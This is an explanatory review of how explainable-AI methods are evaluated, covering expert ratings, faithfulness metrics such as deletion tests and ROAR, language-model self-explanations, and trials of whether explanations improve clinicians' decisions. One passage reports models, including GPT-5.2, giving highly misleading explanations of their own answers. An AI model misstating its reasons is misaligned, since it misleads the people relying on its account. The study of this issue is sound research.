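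Experts usually rate how clear or helpful an explanation is, and they may have good reasons for their ratings that are unrelated to faithfulness. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques they saw. One complained that the map didn't show how confident the model was. Another said it focused on the most obvious structures and neglected the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

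Both criticisms are fair for a surgical tool. But if the network did rely on the obvious structures, the map the second surgeon criticized was faithful. A map redrawn to highlight the dangerous areas would have pleased that surgeon more, but it would have misrepresented what the network relied on.

High ratings have the same weakness. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation. The method's maps didn't change in the 2018 experiments, although it passed the randomisation test on chest X-rays. The specialists were judging different networks, so these results don't show that they approved of false explanations. But nothing in their ratings indicated that the method's faithfulness was in dispute.

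In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which a total of 861 clinicians evaluated explanations. They sorted the outcomes into understanding, trust, decisions, usefulness, preference and safety, with no category for faithfulness. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured understanding, 25 reported that explanations had a positive effect.

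Even those ratings need some caution. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of model output. An expert who misreads a heatmap may approve of something it doesn't show.

Approval from people who know machine learning isn't good evidence of faithfulness either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 about SHAP and about a type of model that people can read directly. Many trusted the tools too much and accepted suspicious output. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The data scientists knew far more about models than a typical radiologist does, but they still judged explanations partly by whether they could tell a sensible story about the output.

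*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), found that explanation methods often disagreed about the same prediction, for instance about which inputs mattered most. Practitioners tended to settle these disagreements with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can define importance differently, as the Shapley values for the loan model did. But choosing the more familiar method doesn't test whether either explanation is faithful.

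Experts might still find faults by inspection, as they did with the horse photographs and the pneumonia rule. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added misleading signals to images and trained networks to rely on them, so they knew which signal each network used. The explanations did little to help someone who didn't already know what to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some feature attributions also highlighted a misleading signal when the network didn't use it, much as heatmaps did in the later watermark experiment. Experts therefore can't rule out a shortcut just because they see nothing suspicious, and anything suspicious they do see may be a false alarm.

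### How much approval should change our minds

A short calculation shows what a study would need to know before it could treat approval as evidence of faithfulness. Let $F$ mean that a heatmap is faithful, $U$ that it is unfaithful, and $A$ that an expert approves of it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(U \mid A)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(A \mid U)}$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose experts would approve of 80% of faithful heatmaps, because the network usually relies on the tumour, and 70% of unfaithful ones, because these closely follow the anatomy. If we initially give a heatmap a 50% chance of being faithful, approval raises that to only 53%. If experts approved of just 20% of unfaithful heatmaps, it would rise to 80%.

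These numbers are invented, and applied studies rarely measure the real ones. The approval rate for unfaithful heatmaps could be high, because edge detectors and average masks closely resemble real explanations. The rate for faithful heatmaps depends on whether the network uses sensible evidence, which is often what the study was meant to find out.

Researchers can estimate one of the missing rates by using heatmaps from a randomised copy of the network as placebo explanations. If experts clearly prefer the real heatmaps, those heatmaps probably reflect something the network learned that makes sense to a doctor. Even then, the network may depend mainly on something else that the heatmaps leave out.

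Without such a control, a radiologist can still usefully judge whether a heatmap highlights a real lesion, whether colleagues would understand it, and whether the highlighted area would be a good reason for the diagnosis. Al-Hammad and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that expert appraisal shows whether an explanation looks clinically plausible, while a structured reader study is needed to show whether it changes what clinicians do. Neither expert appraisal nor a reader study shows whether the network used the highlighted area.

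## Do the computational scores measure faithfulness?

A score calculated by running the model can support a narrow claim about what happens when certain inputs change, but not the general claim that an explanation is faithful. Such a score depends directly on what the model does, unlike expert approval, such as a radiologist's rating, which is weak evidence of faithfulness. But it measures how the model reacts to only one kind of alteration, which the tester chooses, and different reasonable choices often lead to different explanation methods scoring best.

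### The choice of reference value

In the loan example, the deletion test favoured the true ranking over the officer's false one when all reference values were 0. Now suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone from the same postcode, so that the reference postcode is 1:

| Step | True order | Output | False order | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing deleted | 1.0 | Nothing deleted | 1.0 |
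| 1 | Debt | 0.4 | Debt | 0.4 |
| 2 | Postcode | 0.4 | Employment | 0.4 |
| 3 | Employment | 0.4 | Postcode | 0.4 |
| Area | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |

Deleting the postcode now replaces a 1 with a 1, so the output stays the same. Deleting employment doesn't change the output either, because the model doesn't use employment. The test therefore no longer distinguishes an input the model uses from one it doesn't.

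Infidelity, which checks the values an explanation assigns rather than their order, has the same weakness. An explanation might give debt 0.5 and both other inputs, including the postcode, 0. With reference values of 0, its infidelity is 0.065, thirteen times that of the true explanation. With a reference postcode of 1, both explanations score 0.005. A lender that wanted to hide the postcode could choose this reference and report a correctly calculated, excellent score.

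The purpose of the explanation can narrow the choice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* considers the letters in which US lenders give their main reasons for refusing credit. Such a letter explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the paper recommends comparing the applicant with an approved one, preferably one who only just qualified. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, who proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, illustrated their procedure using a much stronger applicant for comparison, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

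Images offer no such guidance. Researchers replace pixels with black, grey, blur or random colours, and none of these means "no tumour".

### Unfamiliar inputs and the case for retraining

Deleting inputs also creates cases unlike any in the training data. If high debt and short employment always occur together, the training data contains no applicant with short employment and no debt. The loan formula still gives a sensible answer for such an applicant, but a large collection of decision trees may not. The score then reflects how the model handles cases unlike its training data as well as what it normally relies on.

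The size of this effect depends on the type of model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer on photographs with random parts removed. The convolutional network changed its predictions when less was missing, while the transformer kept its predictions even when large parts were gone. No explanation was used to choose the parts, so the difference came from the networks. A heatmap for the convolutional network could therefore get a better deletion score than an equally good heatmap for the transformer.

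Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed retraining as a solution in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses a heatmap to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network has been trained on images with replaced pixels, poor performance probably means that the removed pixels carried information.

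Their results show how misleading a test without retraining can be. A network that correctly classified 76.7% of intact photographs classified only 0.5% correctly after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on photographs damaged in this way reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images.

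Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset in which only four of 16 inputs were informative. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless inputs, which made the ranking look informative, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12.

On large photograph collections, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better under ROAR than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine heatmaps from 15 noisy copies of an image did much better. A third method, which averages these heatmaps without squaring them, did worse than a single heatmap.

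### What retraining changes

ROAR tests a newly trained network instead of the one being explained. Suppose short employment always accompanies high debt in the lender's files. If the lender deletes debt from every file and retrains, the new model can use employment instead and lose no accuracy. Debt would then appear unimportant under ROAR, even though the original model relied on it and ignored employment. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed, so they recommend testing several levels of removal.

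The retrained network may also learn from the shape of the removed area. If a heatmap outlines a handwritten zero and the researcher greys out those pixels, the grey pixels still form a zero. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the positions of missing pixels give the new network extra clues. A later test called ROAD tries to remove these clues by filling each gap with a noisy blend of its surroundings instead of a fixed colour. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that this makes it hard for a network to detect which pixels are missing.

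Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise a more basic objection to both tests. They smoothed existing heatmaps with filters that had no access to the network or the image. Smoothing cannot add information about the network, so it should not make a heatmap more faithful. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. For ROAD, the figures were 76 and 78. Some of the improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive.

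The likely reason is that a solid patch removes more of a photograph's content than scattered pixels do. Song and colleagues removed half of each photograph in a collection of bird photographs, once as random single pixels and once as a random rectangle. Retrained networks classified 71% of the photographs correctly with the single pixels removed, but only 28% with the rectangle removed. Neither mask used any information about a network, yet the rectangle would score as a far better explanation under ROAR.

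They also construct a case in which a worse explanation is certain to get the better ROAR score. The correct label is the result of one coin toss, and a second toss is irrelevant. One model relies on the first toss, and a bad model relies on the second. A faithful explanation identifies a different toss for each model. An explanation that always points to the first toss contains no information about which model it describes, but it scores better because removing the first toss always destroys the information about the label.

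Retraining largely solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but ROAR then measures whether the highlighted pixels help to predict the label, which is a fact about the data rather than about the original model. This may suit a biologist looking for informative genes, but it doesn't help a loan applicant who wants to know what the lender's current model used.

### Tests of the metrics themselves

A good metric should give consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using 10,000 small photographs, one network, four saliency methods and an edge detector. They measured how fast the output fell when they altered the highest-ranked pixels first, and how slowly it fell when they started with the lowest-ranked. They also altered pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's importance with the change in output. They ran each test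 twice, first replacing pixels with the average colour and then with random colours.

When Tomsett and colleagues altered the highest-ranked pixels first, the gradient multiplied by the input scored best if the pixels were replaced with the average colour, but SHAP scored best if they were replaced with random colours. Starting from the lowest-ranked pixels reversed the order of the methods, and the edge detector scored best. Since an edge detector ignores the network, a test on which it scores best cannot be measuring faithfulness alone. The researchers think it did so well because it gives low ranks to large areas of uniform colour, such as plain sky, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

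They then checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order across photographs, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector because that method had been ranked consistently.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a metric is faulty, because one method may really explain frogs better and another trucks. But it makes an average less useful. A hospital might choose the method with the best average score and still show a doctor a poor heatmap for a particular patient. With 10,000 photographs, the error bars on an average are tiny even when individual scores vary widely.

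Different metrics also correlated weakly. For SHAP heatmaps, the correlation between the one-pixel-at-a-time score and the highest-first score was 0.00, and for the other methods it was at most 0.34. Scores that replaced the same pixels in the same order but with a different colour had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues stress that one network cannot show how unreliable metrics are in general, and they advise users to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

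Sarpong and Commey conclude that researchers should use several metrics and report where they disagree. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) treats the testing of metrics as a research problem of its own and presents MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying reliable metrics. However, a user who has to choose a metric by its results needs some idea of why metrics disagree.

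### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives a less critical explanation of why the metrics disagree. It argues that "faithful" means "accurate about the model", but that a heatmap or a list of numbers does not specify exactly what is being claimed about the model. Someone has to decide which altered cases to compare with the original, which reaction of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The paper rewrites eight common metrics in these terms and shows that they differ only in those decisions.

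A constructed example shows how much the metrics' results can differ. A model with four inputs gives a case a score of 20. Removing each input on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations. Infidelity is calculated by removing single inputs, and the other two metrics are calculated from the two highest-ranked inputs.

| Importance given to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
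|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each metric ranks a different explanation highest, and none of the metrics is wrong. The first explanation correctly predicts what happens when one input is removed. But keeping only its top two inputs gives a score of 1, while keeping only the second and third inputs gives 7. The third explanation identifies which of the three pairs lowers the score the most when both inputs are removed.

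The paper's other example could matter to a real credit applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to a refusal score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 each, so a letter giving two reasons for the refusal would name missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named problems. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

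Ranking each input by the effect of changing it alone would fix this letter but fail in other cases. If either of two problems triggers the same penalty and both are present, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither would seem to matter. The paper concludes that no formula is right for every purpose, so lenders have to justify their choice of formula by what the letter is for.

This account explains many disagreements, but probably not all of them. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims about a network, but average grey and random colours don't seem to, so when these reference values produce different winners, the cause looks more like measurement error. The paper leaves open whether the choice of reference value changes the claim or only the quality of the measurement. An applied study can handle differences between claims by stating its own claim precisely, but for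 measurement error it has to repeat the test with other settings and check whether the result holds.

### Pooled scores from medical imaging

If scores depend this much on the settings, averaging them across studies is risky. *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) pooled 67 studies of medical images and reported an average fidelity of 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP. Fidelity here is the correlation between the importance of image regions and the change in the prediction when those regions are covered. A reader could easily conclude from these averages that hospitals should switch to LIME.

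The pooled studies did not measure the same thing. Singh and colleagues report that more than 75% of the variation between results was due to real differences between the studies rather than chance, and list the lack of standard protocols as a limitation. Tomsett and colleagues measured a similar correlation by altering single pixels, and the average was close to zero for every method, including a version of SHAP. The gap between 0.38 and roughly zero may come more from the difference between pixels and patches, or from the networks and images, than from SHAP.

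This comparison may also have favoured LIME, because LIME fits its explanations to the effects of greying out patches of the image, and the fidelity test covers parts of the image too.

The review also interprets its own numbers unreliably. It says that explanations misrepresent the model "in 55–68% of cases", but a correlation doesn't measure a share of cases. Elsewhere it puts the fidelity of both LIME and SHAP at 30 to 40%, which contradicts the 0.81. The pooled figures are good evidence that published scores vary widely, but they are not a sound basis for choosing a method.

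An explanation can have a high fidelity score and still be wrong. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Guidotti that compared explanations with known correct answers. Some methods missed relevant inputs or gave them the wrong weights, and methods that explain with rules missed more of the conditions as the number of inputs grew.

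### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their own answers in sentences. These explanations don't usually score each input, so there is no ranking for a deletion curve to test. Researchers have developed other metrics, but these also give conflicting results. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness metrics to choose which of a model's explanations to include in its instructions as worked examples. The metrics often ranked different explanations as the most faithful, and the choice affected how much the examples helped. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for checking faithfulness metrics and applies it to the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer.

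Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use forward simulation, with language models in place of human participants. A model reads a patient's details, for example, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient who differs in at most two details and predicts what the first model will answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

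$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Both patients come from a real dataset, which avoids the strange cases that deletion creates.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains of 11 to 37%. The average gain ranged from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for a diabetes dataset. Some models answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how predictable they can be. For one of these models, the measured gain was 36%, and a perfect predictor could have reached at most 78%.

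A helpful explanation might still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced average gains of 30 to 36%, depending on the family, and the substitutes 28 to 33%. They interpret the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It does appear in all five families, but the substitutes delivered about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require access to the model being explained. (The substitutes may still be partly accurate, since models trained on similar text probably use similar criteria.)

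In the same experiment, between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors answered wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. A good average gain does not reveal such cases, and Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may not be enough where safety matters.

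### Language models as judges of explanations

Some teams also use language models to grade explanations. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) combines three automated scores for explanations of answers to questions about images. The first is the share of the explanation's claims that a second model confirms from the image when they are rephrased as yes-or-no questions. The second measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. The third is the share of relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

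All three scores compare the explanation with the image, the question or the possible answers, and none involves rerunning the original model on altered inputs. An explanation such as "a rider is sitting on a horse" could get full marks for a photograph even if the model had recognised the horse from a source tag in the corner. The scores measure whether an explanation is true of the image, which is useful for catching invented details, but they don't measure whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

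Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, all of whom said that automated judges were becoming a popular choice. Those in industry said they almost always used automated judges by default, because they rarely had time to collect human ratings. But they had trouble interpreting the results. One said, "The most important issue is making sense of the score." Another said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it", which makes expert approval the test again. A professor described a better practice, in which people label a small part of the data and the team compares those labels with the automated scores.

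The team then built a tool that displays the evidence behind each score and tried it with 16 researchers and practitioners. The participants found more potentially faulty explanations and scores with it than with a spreadsheet-style display, although some preferred the simpler display for inspecting single cases. The tool evidently helps people question the scores, but the scores still don't measure faithfulness.

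### Evaluation Cards

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose that anyone who introduces a metric should publish a short form with it. The form covers what the metric is meant to measure, its assumptions, how its inventors tested it, when it fails, and how an explanation could score well without being good. It also covers which metric should take priority when two give conflicting results, and why. They based the form on eleven surveys, which together showed that authors often omit this information.

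Their sample card for the deletion test warns that an explanation could score well by picking pixels whose removal lowers the model's confidence merely by making the image look unnatural. It also warns that when inputs are correlated, the model can rely on a redundant input that is still present. The card advises against using the deletion test alone.

The card also shows how easily documentation goes wrong. It describes a good result as a "high" score, but in the usual version of the test, a faithful explanation produces a small area under the curve. The form needs fields for the formula and for whether higher or lower scores are better, but it has neither. Gipiškis and Kurasova admit that the card can't settle what explanations should achieve. Because they designed it for new metrics, it also doesn't cover the settings of a particular applied study, which often determine the result.

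### Scores an applied study can defend

Claims about a specific change to the model's input are the easiest to defend. The claim "Moving this applicant out of the postcode lowers the refusal score by 0.4" needs no metric, because anyone with access to the model can make the change and check the result. A lender can repeat the change for every applicant on file and report the range of effects. The lender should leave out combinations of inputs that could not occur, or report them separately.

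A parameter randomisation test needs no reference value, and it is easy to defend if the study uses it only to reject explanations. Synthetic data with a known answer can support a claim about the explanation method, but not about the explanations it produces for the study's own model.

Deletion and insertion scores are defensible as comparisons. For the brain tumour classifier, the comparison region should match the highlighted one in both size and shape. A random solid patch and random scattered pixels can have very different effects, as the bird photographs showed. Heatmaps from other patients would make good controls because they have realistic shapes. The study should use at least two replacement values, start from both ends of the ranking, and report the spread of results across scans as well as the average.

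A single "faithfulness score" from a toolkit's default settings is hard to defend, and comparing it with a score from another paper is harder still. ROAR scores belong in studies of which inputs are informative, and scores from language-model judges in studies of whether a written explanation fits the evidence. If two reasonable replacement values produce opposite rankings of the explanation methods, the study should report both rankings without naming a best method.

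## Do explanations and their scores lead to better decisions?

On average, explanations do little to improve the decisions of people who already see a model's prediction, and no study appears to have shown that a computational metric predicts when they will help more. A faithful explanation can improve a decision only if the reader understands it and acts on what it reveals. Few experiments have tested this whole sequence, but several have tested parts of it.

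### From a correct explanation to an understood model

Researchers rarely know how correct a real explanation is, so Baer and colleagues built a forward simulation task in which they could control correctness. They drew each plot as a random line of 200 points and added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide at a random place. One group saw fully correct heatmaps, which highlighted the added shape. For three other groups, they shifted the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that shape. The random line also had peaks and valleys, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. They also had to learn which class the highlighted shape indicated from the AI's answers during training.

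| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a 15-percentage-point loss in accuracy to a 2-point gain.

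Participants did not do meaningfully worse at 55% than at 70%, and Baer and colleagues suggest that understanding depends on a threshold somewhere above 70%. But participants at 70% were only 4.4 points better than guessing, so their scores may have levelled off because they had little room left to fall. Either way, a heatmap that was still mostly in the right place was almost useless for this task.

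Even with perfect explanations, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups reached 16. Less correct explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of these 11 may have learned to use the highlighted shape without being able to state the rule. Conversely, about 40% of the people in the two lowest groups said they understood how the AI worked, although they could barely predict it.

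The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a 70% correct heatmap is uninformative or worse than no heatmap. The data were also deliberately abstract, whereas a radiologist might recover from a slightly misplaced heatmap by recognising the lesion beside it. Real explanations can also go wrong in other ways, as when the loan officer's preferred explanation attributes the decision to employment instead of the postcode. Applied studies therefore can't use 70% as a pass mark, especially since nobody knows what deletion score it would correspond to.

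### Most of the gain comes from the prediction

Understanding a model is only a step towards better decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people classified cases and researchers counted the correct decisions. The experiments used different tasks, so Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

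$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average with explanations} - \text{average in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation between people}}$$

In an analysis of about 4,589 participants, people who saw a prediction and an explanation did better than people with no AI support, with a moderate effect size of 0.52. That figure combines the benefits of the prediction and the explanation. A separate analysis of 7,706 participants compared the same kind of support with a prediction alone, and the effect size was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

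If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would be worth about five points and an effect of 0.09 about one. Citing the larger figure as the benefit of explanations would overstate their benefit, because most of that gain comes from the model.

Even the average of 0.09 may be too high. In the experiments that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the average was 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall average falls to 0.07, and its confidence interval includes zero.

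The type of explanation made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which show a change to the case that would reverse the output. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

Haag could not test whether more faithful explanations helped more, because most of the studies didn't report how valid their explanations were. The average therefore mixes good and bad explanations in unknown proportions, which could hide a real benefit from the good ones. The analysis also compares explanations with a prediction alone rather than with a placebo, so part of the 0.09 may not come from the explanations' content, as the random highlighting in the hotel review study suggests.

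A single trial would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Clinical trials are much smaller, so a null result from one doesn't rule out a small benefit. These trials can still show roughly how much of the gain comes from the prediction and how much from the explanation.

Three studies with clinicians allow that comparison. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used the same three stages with nine sonographers and a junior specialist, who estimated the length of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The explanations showed parts of earlier images that the model identified as similar. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians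 could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger trial, led by Sarah Jabbour and published in 2023, in which hospital clinicians judged the causes of patients' respiratory failure. Half of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions.

| Participants and measure | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
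| 10 ultrasound clinicians, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| 457 hospital clinicians, accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |

In the first two studies, the extra gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. Since the explanations always came last, practice may account for part of it. In Jabbour's trial, the explanations added 1.5 points to a gain of 2.9, and the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap widely. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both diagnoses, from 66.2% to 72.3%, and that adding explanations produced no significant further gain.

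Reviews can attribute to explanations improvements that came from the predictions. Ud Din and colleagues report that 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions found a positive effect. They count the neurosurgeon study among these, citing its rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the prediction. The positive effects in the 23 studies therefore can't all be attributed to explanations.

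The same review reaches a more sceptical conclusion from its eight studies with a low risk of bias. In one of these, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when they saw more detailed explanations than when they saw the simplest AI output. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses, so the study can't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the predictions. A different study in real clinics, at three centres, did report better diagnoses, but 31 of the 51 studies in the review have a high risk of bias, often because they involved fewer than ten clinicians.

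Explanations also affect people differently, which an average doesn't show. Some of Nicolson and colleagues' participants estimated less accurately once they had explanations, while others improved. Those who later called the explanations helpful had tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions about AI didn't predict who would. The study had only ten participants, so it could have missed such a predictor. Still, a hospital can't assume that explanations that help its clinicians on average help every one of them.

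### When the model is wrong

Explanations could still be useful if they helped people catch a model's errors, even if they had little effect on ordinary cases. Jabbour's trial tested this. Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that gave every patient aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. The heatmaps for this model highlighted bone density and other signs of age outside the lungs, which is about as clear a warning as a heatmap can give.

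The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered about two points, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, although its best estimate is that about four fifths of the lost accuracy was not recovered.

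One possible reason is that clinicians didn't know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants were unaware that models could be systematically biased. A doctor who doesn't know that a model can use age as a shortcut has little reason to treat a highlighted bone as a warning. The researchers suggest that clinicians may need training with explanations, or that text might work better than images.

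Written explanations don't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

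The consequences depend on how often the AI is right. If that share is $p$, and those percentages hold for all cases, accuracy changes by

$$4.7\,p - 2.3\,(1-p)$$

percentage points. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 3.3 points. With one that is right 30% of the time, it falls slightly.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, which corresponds to $p = 1$. Anything that made participants follow the advice more often would have improved their scores. The paper acknowledges this limitation, although its title presents the improvement without qualification.

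Some experiments found that explanations had no effect, whether the AI was right or wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw a prediction first and an explanation afterwards. After they saw the explanation, their share of correct answers stayed at 33.67% when the AI was wrong and fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%, when it was right.

Ud Din and colleagues found only six imaging studies that explicitly tested whether explanations reduce the risk of accepting a wrong output, and two of them reported a benefit. They also describe an experiment, outside their main sample, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. The experimenters had designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't account for the result.

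The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study with a more favourable result. Explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, the review also lists this study among those in which reliance on AI was associated with problems such as over-reliance or confirmation bias. Both findings can be true, because overall performance can improve even if clinicians accept more of the incorrect recommendations.

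### Satisfaction compared with what people learned

Researchers would not need such trials if they could measure an explanation's benefit by asking people whether they liked it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether this works with 189 people who had to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security retirement benefits. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends on how long someone lives and, for couples, on both partners' benefits.

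Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group saw nothing else. A second group also received a placebo explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most. A third group received an "actionable" explanation, which might add that the person would live a long time and should therefore wait for higher payments. All three groups then solved ten new cases without help.

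| Group | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Actionable explanations | 2.52 years |
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Placebo explanations | 3.05 years |

The group with actionable explanations had a significantly lower average error than the placebo group and earned a significantly larger cash bonus, which shrank with each year of error. It also earned a larger bonus than the group without explanations, but the difference in their average error was not quite significant. The placebo group did no better than the group without explanations.

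Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were actionable or empty, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. A team relying on satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to choose the actionable explanations, even though those were the ones that worked.

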